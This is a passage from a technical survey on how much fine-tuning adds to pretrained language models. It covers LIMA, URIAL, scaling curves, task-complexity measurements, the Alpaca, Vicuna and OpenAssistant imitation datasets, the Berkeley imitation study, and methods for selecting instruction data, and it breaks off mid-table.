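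Models prompted with URIAL handle follow-ups poorly partly because its examples are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing less than half of the gap. LIMA's 30 dialogues had a similar effect.

They also found that URIAL's success was partly due to Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which always take the most probable token and penalize repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the prompt helped less than it had seemed to. But the result favours the hypothesis, since the untuned model already followed instructions fairly well.

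The most direct comparison used the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning, drawn from SkillMix, a set of 4,000. On first questions, Mistral-7B v0.2 did about equally well with either method up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting at 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Prompting stopped improving at around 30 examples, while fine-tuning was still improving at 4,000. Fine-tuning on single exchanges also raised scores on follow-up questions, while adding more single exchanges to the prompt lowered them.

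A prompt can't fully replace fine-tuning, but this doesn't prove that fine-tuning adds new abilities. Base models may just make poor use of long prompts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the style of the answers from examples in a prompt, but that the examples give too weak a signal for adding many more to help.

### Style settles early and skill keeps improving

MT-Bench mostly measures how good an answer looks to GPT-4. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with checkable answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one skill at a time, starting with 100 examples and increasing the number until the data ran out or reached 10,000. They then fitted a power law to the scores:

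$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and skill. A larger $b$ means extra data helps less. Multiplying the data by 10 multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, which gives the last column below for Llama 3 8B.

| Skill | Training data | $b$ | Relative gain from 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
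| Maths (GSM8K) | GSM8K | 7.66 | 35% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | SubQA | 7.77 | 34% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | Conifer | 11.90 | 21% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | Dolly | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | StarCoder Self-Align | 23.43 | 10% |

For maths, $a$ is 19.47, so the curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. It can only describe the tested range, because it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The two rows for instruction following use the same model and test, but Conifer's prompts are full of constraints, like IFEval's, and Dolly's aren't. The value of extra data therefore depended a good deal on which data was added.

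The researchers next asked GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. On maths and multi-step questions, formatting had mostly stopped improving by 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the training set grew to its full size. The superficial alignment hypothesis fits the results for the first 100 examples well but doesn't explain the later gains.

One experiment compared Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. On GSM8K, the LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths-tuned model solved 46.5%. On multi-step questions the scores were 21% and 36%, though that test has only 100 questions. The task examples came from the same sources as the tests, which gave the task-tuned models an advantage, but the gap in maths is too large to dismiss. A general set of 1,000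 good answers doesn't bring out everything a base model could do after training on 1,000 examples of the task.

GPT-4o compared the same two models' answers to the maths problems, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study. It rated the LIMA-tuned model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24%. GPT-4o rated chatty explanations above correct ones, so such a win rate can hide a large difference in skill.

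Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and wrote a two-step question about each. After training on the events, the base model answered 37 questions correctly, while a model that had first practised multi-step questions about older facts answered 55. The researchers take this as evidence that models aren't limited to what they learned in pretraining. But the practice data taught the model to recall the event and then work step by step, and a defender of the hypothesis could call that a format too, because the word is vague enough to cover many apparent counterexamples.

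Two scaling curves from September 2026 show how much the value of extra examples varies. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, already a capable assistant, to answer questions about long documents, using training answers written by a larger Qwen model. Its score on CL-bench, which gives credit only when an answer meets every requirement, rose from 13.7% untrained to 20.2% with 1,000 examples and 22.8% with 9,625. The first 1,000 examples brought about 70% of the improvement, but the curve was still rising. When Kimi-K3, the strongest of the three models used to write training answers, answered the same questions, the trained model scored only 19.7%, a bigger difference than the last 8,625 examples made.

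In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) found that the gains from more data leveled off sooner. They trained Qwen-3-8B on the narrow task of copying out the clauses on which two accounts of an event agree, conflict or differ in coverage. A quarter of their 16,916 training pairs gave about nine tenths of the full set's gain on agreements and conflicts. Even with all the data, the model scored only 51 out of 100 on conflicts, so leveling off doesn't mean a model has mastered the task.

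### Measuring adaptation in kilobytes

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much fine-tuning adds. One example may be a single sentence or a long proof, and a model can also adapt through a prompt or a small change to its weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

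$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program $P$ is a Python script plus any data it needs, and $P_\theta$ is that program running with access to the model. The program's length excludes the model and standard software libraries. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model.

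No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest at each score. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some store a small set of extra weights. The programs store their text compressed with the model's own predictions. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, so text the model predicts well takes up little space.

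For example, with GSM8K as the task and Olmo 3 32B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, as $\theta$, a program of 4,358 bits (0.54 kilobytes) got 72.2% of the problems right, so $C(T_{72.2\%} \mid \theta)$ is at most 0.54 kilobytes. Most of the program is the script, which takes 2,832 bits for training or 3,704 for prompting, leaving at most about 190 bytes for compressed examples. Reaching 78.4% took 151 kilobytes, about 280 times as much. The model's weights, at 2 bytes each, fill about 64 gigabytes.

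For English-to-French translation, only half a kilobyte was also enough to raise Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, each of the three base models tested reached its best score with just over 1.25 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the final pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. The pretrained Olmo needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference to the scores. Post-training had already done most of the adapting, so the program still needed was hundreds or thousands of times shorter. It also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score, for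 example, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers point out that both models' post-training data included material aimed at these two tests, which could explain some of the effect.

The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The program is roughly the size of the whole model because it stores a complete set of retrained weights. All of these program lengths are upper bounds, and this one is probably far longer than necessary. The GSM8K training data compresses to under 4 megabytes, and a program that contained the data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights.

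### How both sides can be right

Both sides could cite Olmo 3 32B's results on GSM8K. Half a kilobyte of information is enough to turn a poor maths model into a decent one, the kind of result that LIMA and URIAL led people to expect. Gaining the next six points takes far more information, which fits the slow improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. They took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should *saturate* performance, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it as meaning only that a short program reaches a high score.

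This settles part of the dispute by making the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The researchers set no maximum length for a "short" program and no minimum for a "high" score because they see no principled way to choose either, so it is hard to say what result would refute the claim. They also can't measure how long the program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they can't calculate how much of the necessary information pretraining supplied.

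Their version also drops the idea that fine-tuning teaches format. As plain text, 151 kilobytes would hold about 25,000 words, much more than anyone needs to describe the tone and layout of an answer. The measurements support the view that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for these tasks, but they don't show that the rest is only style.

A short program can also take a lot of work to find. A six-digit safe code contains only about 20 bits of information, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it. For example, when a program stores a few extra weights, they trained those weights on the full dataset. For GSM8K, someone had to produce 395,000 maths problems with solutions for that dataset, but each problem adds only about 10 bytes after compression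 because the model can predict most of the text.

For a developer choosing between public and private data, the effort needed to find good examples can matter more than their number. A public set of 1,000 examples, including small reasoning datasets such as s1 and LIMO, may be what remains after a laborious search through a much larger pool. For the IFEval measurements, no training set existed, so the researchers took 15,000 prompts and had Olmo 3 32B Thinking, a model already trained by reinforcement learning on those same prompts, write 10 answers to each. They kept the correct answers and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. Although 1.25 megabytes were enough to adapt a base model to IFEval, that figure doesn't include the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers or the reinforcement learning that had taught it to answer correctly.

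## Alpaca, Vicuna and the tests of imitation data

In the spring of 2023, three projects found cheap ways to collect tens of thousands of chat examples. Stanford's Alpaca generated them with an OpenAI model, Vicuna used people's existing conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write them. All three reported results close to those of an OpenAI assistant. Researchers at Berkeley then trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models highly, although the training hadn't improved the models' knowledge or coding.

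### How a model writes its own training data

Alpaca's method came from the University of Washington, where Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 produce instruction data with very little human writing. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. GPT-3 then expanded this pool by repeating four steps:

1. **Write instructions.** GPT-3 sees eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier rounds, and continues the list.
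2. **Sort them.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as labelling an email as promotional or not.
3. **Write examples.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the answer. For classification tasks it picks the label first and then writes an input to fit, because otherwise its inputs lean towards one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
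4. **Filter.** A program rejects instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool or that mention things a text model can't handle, such as images. It also removes faulty examples, including those whose answer just repeats the input. The remaining instructions join the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. The data was noisy. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found an acceptable answer in 58% of them and no fault of any kind in 54%. The average answer was 19 words long.

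Training on the data still improved GPT-3. Its score on test tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, measured by overlap with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. Text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 using private human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 practical requests, such as writing emails, the tuned model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001.

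This is one of the fairer comparisons with private data, because both models started from GPT-3 and no assistant had written the public examples. Its weaknesses are that the graders had helped write the 252 requests and that text-davinci-001 was an early assistant, which OpenAI had already surpassed with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Wang and colleagues also found that human ratings improved with more instructions but almost leveled off after 16,000. When they had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers to the same instructions, the tuned model did 10% better. At that point, the choice of model that wrote the answers mattered more than adding examples.

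### Alpaca's change of teacher

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. According to Stanford's notes on the code, the team also dropped the sorting step, asked for 20 instructions at a time, and kept one example per instruction. The resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

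Changing the teacher also affected what the experiment could show. The Washington dataset didn't depend on anyone's alignment data because GPT-3 was a base model, but Alpaca's dataset did because OpenAI had already post-trained text-davinci-003.

Five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the Washington test requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, a win rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 58% if the verdicts are treated as independent. The test didn't include ChatGPT, which scored well above Alpaca when other researchers later had GPT-4 grade both. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation was limited, and reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, an answer that was decades out of date.

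### Vicuna and the meaning of 90%

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) started from about 70,000 conversations on ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Their advantages over Alpaca's examples were that real users wrote the prompts and many conversations ran over several turns. The team removed some poor or inappropriate material, split long conversations into pieces, and tuned LLaMA 13B on the result for about $300.

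Vicuna's announcement claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a note at the asterisk calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 wrote 80 questions and compared the two models' answers to each, grading both out of 10. Vicuna's grades totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, a ratio of 92%.

That ratio doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. Plain LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, earned 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, when GPT-4 graded the two against each other. The grades also depended on the opponent. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna's total was 638 when graded against ChatGPT and 704 when graded against Alpaca. A count of verdicts is easier to interpret. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's equal or better on the other 45%.

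Vicuna showed what cheap data could do, but its dataset wasn't public. LMSYS released the model's weights but had no plan to release the conversations it was trained on.

### OpenAssistant: a dataset written by volunteers

The third project used volunteers instead of a company's model as the teacher. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 people through a website. Some wrote prompts, and others replied as if they were the assistant, often after looking things up. Other volunteers rated messages for quality and ranked competing replies to the same prompt.

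The resulting dataset consists of branching conversations, in which an opening prompt has several replies and each reply can have several follow-ups. The full release has 161,443 messages (8,576 of them synthetic) in 35 languages. It includes 10,968 conversation trees that volunteers had finished and moderators had checked. Because volunteers ranked the replies, the dataset contains preference data as well as demonstrations.

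Kilcher and colleagues report a preference study in which their model won 48.3% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, won 51.7%. The figures add up to 100%, so they must either exclude ties or split them between the models.

The best-known model trained on this data is Guanaco, from *QLoRA* (2023). The QLoRA tuning method compresses the base model's weights to 4 bits each, freezes them, and trains a small set of added weights, so one consumer graphics card can tune a 33-billion-parameter model in under 12 hours.

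To train Guanaco, the researchers kept only the volunteers' top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation and ran ordinary supervised training. They used the rankings to filter the examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If they used only finished conversation trees and took one path through each, the training set had at most about 11,000 conversations.

### Guanaco against ChatGPT

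On Vicuna's 80 questions, GPT-4 gave Guanaco 65B 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The figure is an average over both orders of presentation, 96.7% in one and 101.9% in the other, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The researchers considered this scale too vague and preferred Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points when its answer wins a comparison and loses them when it doesn't, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

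$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Model | Human raters, Vicuna questions | GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna questions | GPT-4 as judge, OpenAssistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

The human ratings imply that people would prefer Guanaco 65B to ChatGPT 65% of the time. But ChatGPT was slightly ahead on the 953 OpenAssistant prompts, even though those prompts came from the same volunteer project as Guanaco's training data. Guanaco 65B had a 29% chance of beating GPT-4 according to human ratings, but only 13% according to GPT-4's own ratings. *QLoRA* lists this preference for its own answers among GPT-4's biases as a judge.

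The human ratings have problems too. Raters scored the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco level with its 33-billion-parameter version and far above ChatGPT, which is hard to believe of a model that size. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and when the researchers compared Guanaco's answers with ChatGPT's, they also often disagreed about which was better.

Guanaco still has a stronger claim to independence than any other model here, since OpenAssistant's rules forbade volunteers from using GPT models. On this evidence, people without access to a company's alignment data could write a dataset that made a good chatbot by the standards of early 2023. That doesn't mean Guanaco could do everything ChatGPT could. *QLoRA* names mathematics as Guanaco's biggest weakness. Asked to factorize 1,833, Guanaco called it a prime and then gave a factorization that multiplies out to 306. The paper's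 correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, since it equals 2,193. The correct factorization is 3 × 13 × 47.

### Eight datasets on one base model

The same researchers tuned LLaMA on eight datasets, using only supervised training. The table shows the results for LLaMA 13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on Vicuna's questions, where GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Training data | Kind of data | MMLU | Chat score, relative to ChatGPT |
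|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.9% | |
| OpenAssistant | Crowd-sourced conversations | 46.4% | 90.4% |
| Alpaca | Written by a model | 47.8% | 69.4% |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowd-sourced conversations | 44.6% | 62.5% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Written by a model | 48.1% | 60.5% |
| Chip2 | Mixed | 41.6% | 59.5% |
| Longform | Mixed | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Self-Instruct | Written by a model | 33.3% | 49.1% |
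| FLAN v2 | Collected research tasks | 51.4% | 47.0% |

Training on FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU score and the worst chat results, while training on OpenAssistant gave the best chat results but slightly lowered the MMLU score. *QLoRA* concludes that how well a model does on a test depends on how closely its training data resembles that test. This is also the simplest explanation for the conflicting LIMA results on MPT models.

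The base model mattered much more for knowledge than the choice of dataset. Untuned LLaMA scored 35.1% on MMLU at 7 billion parameters and 63.4% at 65 billion. At the larger size, only the FLAN v2 dataset raised the score, by half a point.

### The Berkeley test of imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether training a model on ChatGPT's answers gives it ChatGPT's abilities. They built one dataset for broad imitation, which means copying everything ChatGPT does, and another for imitating it on a single task.

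The broad set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Its prompts overlapped much less with one another than those in Super-Natural Instructions, so a lack of variety probably doesn't explain the results. For the narrow set, the researchers took ten items from Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with short answers.

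They tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of the broad data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure counts every tie in the imitator's favor, as LIMA's 43% did.

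The researchers were impressed at first, but then ran tests with known answers. Models trained on broad imitation data scored no better than their base models on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a coding test), and sometimes scored worse, regardless of the amount of imitation data.

| Model and training data | Natural Questions, correct |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 17% |
| LLaMA 7B, broad imitation | 10% |
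| LLaMA 7B, 6,000 task examples | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 20% |
| LLaMA 13B, broad imitation | 15% |
| LLaMA 13B, 6,000 task examples | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

Training on the task examples closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, while training on the much larger broad set widened the gap.

Answer format may explain part of both changes. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so a model trained to reply in paragraphs can score zero even on facts it has learned. The task examples taught the model to answer in a few words. They also can't have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so the tuned model probably made better use of facts it already had. *False Promise* likewise describes fine-tuning in general as a light way of getting a model to extract its own knowledge.

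### Why the raters missed the difference

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing the models' answers with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. As an upper bound, they compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set from ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
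| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With 150 million tokens of imitation data, the imitation model's answers were almost as close in style to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to one another. They already matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone at 20 million. A rater who can't check the facts has to judge mostly by style. In one example, a user asks how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older method. Both models write an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the imitation model's is entirely wrong, but most crowd workers would need to study the subject to see that.

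The choice of prompts made this worse. The researchers sensibly removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't grade them reliably, but this excluded one of the skills on which the imitation models had not improved. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

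Imitation models also learned from ChatGPT's outputs to decline requests, a behavior that companies work hard to produce. This made them much less toxic than their base models on prompts designed to draw out offensive text. Gudibande and colleagues regard this as a good use for imitation. A developer with a strong base model can get the persona and much of the caution of a commercial assistant without paying people to write examples.

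### More imitation data or a better base model

As the broad dataset grew, crowd ratings soon leveled off and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Changing the base model from GPT-2 to LLaMA 13B improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, and that imitating ChatGPT broadly from a weak base would need a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

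"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that improving base models helps more than imitating proprietary ones. The results support this for the broad dataset the researchers collected, but less so for imitation in general. On Natural Questions, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the untuned score by 3 points, while training the 7B model on 6,000 task-specific examples raised its score by 5, putting it ahead of the untuned 13B model. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple data collection methods and only supervised training, and that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

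Later work has strengthened the objection that imitation transfers skills when the data covers them. Training on the TinyGSM problems greatly improved the maths of a model smaller than Berkeley's GPT-2. In the 2026 experiment by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, training on a larger Qwen model's answers made a smaller one better at questions about long documents. Both studies used programs or strict criteria to score answers, so a confident style can't explain the gains.

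These results limit the scope of the Berkeley conclusion but don't overturn it. In each case the developers chose a skill and produced thousands or millions of examples of it, as the Berkeley study's own task-specific experiment did on a small scale. A general collection of chats contains few examples of any one skill. Wu and colleagues also started from a capable recent assistant, so their gain is not evidence that a weak base model can catch up across all skills.

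### Whose data is it?

Training on another company's outputs also raises a question of permission. OpenAI's terms in 2023 prohibited using its models to develop competing ones. Taori and colleagues banned commercial use of Alpaca partly for this reason, and also because of LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. LMSYS made its Vicuna demo subject to OpenAI's terms too. Anyone could download Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but that did not give them permission to build a product on them. Human-written data like OpenAssistant's is not subject to OpenAI's terms, and neither is data from later projects that used open-weight models as teachers.

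*False Promise* raises, but doesn't try to answer, the questions of whether open developers should go on advancing by "stealing" from companies such as OpenAI and what legal protection those companies could seek. It argues that a company with a much better base model has little to fear from imitators, because they can copy its style but not its knowledge. A company that tunes an off-the-shelf base model on private data is more exposed, since a rival can start from the same base and copy the behaviour cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues inferred this from their results and didn't test it directly. ChatGPT's base model was private, so none of their imitators could start from it.

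## Choosing a few thousand examples from millions

LIMA's 1,000 examples took a lot of human work to write and select, and later public collections were far too large to sort by hand. One pool assembled in 2025 holds 5.8 million examples. Researchers have therefore built methods that automatically score examples and keep the best, and many report that a small selected subset trains a better assistant than the whole collection. But a method is only useful if it beats a random sample of the same size, and several well-known ones don't, at least when the pool is large and uneven.

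### Scoring examples one at a time

The simplest method is to have a model grade each example. *AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on those 9,000 beat one trained on all 52,000. Alpaca's examples were generated by a model and not checked by humans, so they contained many errors for a filter to remove.

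*DEITA* (2023) added two criteria. One small model rates the complexity of the instruction, another rates the quality of the answer, and DEITA ranks examples by the product of the two ratings. It then works down the ranking and skips any example too similar to one already chosen. With 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, it reported results on a par with those of open models trained on over ten times as much data.

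These two studies made "less is more" look practical, because nobody had to pick the examples by hand. But AlpaGasus used ChatGPT to rate the examples, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* notes that DEITA's rating models were distilled from proprietary ones. A dataset chosen this way isn't fully independent of proprietary alignment data, even if people wrote every answer in it.

*Instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) needs no outside judge. It measures how much the question helps a model predict the answer:

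$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

$L(y \mid x)$ is the model's average loss per token on answer $y$ given question $x$, and $L(y)$ is its loss on the same answer without the question. The IFD score is the first loss divided by the second. If adding the question lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.6 for one answer and from 2.5 to 2.0 for another, their scores are 0.3 and 0.8. The method ranks the second example higher because its answer remains hard to predict even with the question. Some versions divide perplexities instead of losses. That makes the score depend on the difference between the two losses, so the two versions can rank examples differently.

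A high IFD score can mean that a task is demanding or that the answer has little to do with the question, and the ratio alone is not enough to determine which.

### Matching examples to a task

A different approach starts from the tasks the model should do well on. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a method called RDS+, which looks for training examples that resemble a few sample queries from each target task. It runs a language model over every example in the pool and takes the hidden state $h_i$ for each token, a list of numbers from the model's last layer. It then averages them into one list per example:

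$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \cdots + L}$$

Later tokens get more weight because the model computes their hidden states from more of the text. RDS+ processes the sample queries, which come with answers, in the same way. It then measures the *cosine similarity* between each query and each pool example, which is 1 when their two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

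Each pool example now has one score for every query, and a *round-robin* procedure turns these into a dataset. The queries take turns, and each adds the most similar example not yet chosen until the dataset is full. Here is a made-up case with two queries, four pool examples and room for three:

| Pool example | Similarity to a maths query | Similarity to a poetry query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
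| A | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Picking for each query in turn selects A for maths, D for poetry, then B for maths. Picking by average score would have selected A, B and C and left out D, the only example that is much use for poetry. Ivison and colleagues saw the same problem with real data. Similarity scores were higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, so averaging filled the dataset with maths. To build one dataset for several tasks, they gave each pool example a score for each task, equal to its highest score on any of that task's queries, and then picked examples for each task in turn. This beat averaging across tasks by 3 points.

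### Ten thousand examples from two pools

Researchers had tested most selection methods on pools of 100,000 to 200,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues examined whether the methods still worked on millions. They gathered the public datasets behind Tülu 2, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, but skipped the sampling its developers had used to balance them. About 94% of the 5.8 million examples came from FLAN and from Open Orca, a set of FLAN tasks with GPT-written answers.

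They then selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, once from the whole pool and once from a random subset of 200,000. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection for two epochs (passes through the data), so every average below covers seven separately trained models.

| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
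| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, using the GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS uses gradients to estimate how much training on an example would help with the sample queries. Computing these estimates for the whole pool would have taken too much compute.

IFD did worse than random selection, and did even worse when there were more examples to choose from. A larger pool lets any scoring method pick examples with more extreme scores. If the score tracks usefulness, the top 10,000 examples get better, but if it is also high for odd or mismatched answers, a larger pool puts more of those in the selection.

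The IFD average combines a large gain in chat with a large loss on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage. With the full pool, the model trained on IFD-selected data scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.1 for random selection, but 46.6 on SQuAD, compared with 83.6. IFD had picked a large share of ShareGPT conversations, so this is much the same tradeoff seen in the imitation models. Longer answers may also explain part of the chat gain. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Llama 3.1 8B trained on the top tenth of the WizardLM dataset by IFD had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 6.3%, compared with 6.0% for the same model trained on the whole dataset. After correction for length, its win rate was lower, at 12.8% compared with 14.8%.

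Unlike random selection and IFD, RDS+ saw sample queries from the target tasks: 8 for GSM8K, 50 for AlpacaEval and 500 for SQuAD. None were test questions, but they came from the same sources, so RDS+ could tailor the data to each test. That is reasonable for a developer who knows what the model is for, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the chosen examples are good in general.

### Larger selections and unfamiliar tasks

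Ivison and colleagues next built single datasets meant to serve all seven tests. With 326,000 examples, the size of the official Tülu 2 dataset, RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for Tülu 2's own mixture and 47.5 for a balanced random sample. Training on all 5.8 million examples gave 50.8. RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size up to 2.5 million, and with more than a million examples it beat training on the whole pool. Tülu 2's mixture still scored much higher on AlpacaEval, 54.4 to 45.6. RDS+ made up for this mainly on GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 to Tülu 2's 22.7.

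They also replaced the task queries with prompts from Arena-Hard, so the selection no longer used samples from the tests. On the Tülu 2 pool the average barely fell, to 50.4, which suggests that a good general set of queries can replace task queries. This didn't work on the Tülu 3 pool. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 selected examples, Arena-Hard queries gave the best AlpacaEval score of any method but an average of only 67.3, compared with 74.6 for random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with task queries. Arena-Hard's prompts are hard technical requests in English, and the model lost most on SQuAD and on a multilingual question test. Similarity search selects examples that resemble the queries, so it can leave out examples of skills the queries don't cover.

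### Subsets that beat the whole pool

Two studies from 2026 report that a small subset can beat training on everything. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tülu 3's released dataset, without sample queries. Their method trains a small network to break each conversation into a few dozen "concepts", some broad and some narrow. It then adds examples so as to maximize a total of roughly this form:

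$$F(S) = \sum_{f} \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i z_{if} \Big)^{0.85}$$

Here $z_{if}$ is how strongly example $i$ expresses concept $f$, and $\omega_i$ is a weight based on DEITA's quality rating. Because the exponent is below 1, each further example of the same concept adds less, which favours variety. The method also sets quotas that favour longer conversations, because DEITA's quality rating tends to favour short ones.

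The researchers trained five base models for three epochs on either the subset or the full dataset. They averaged the scores on six tests with right answers and, separately, on three chat benchmarks graded by a model judge.

| Base model | Right answers, full pool | Right answers, 50,000 | Judged chat, full pool | Judged chat, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
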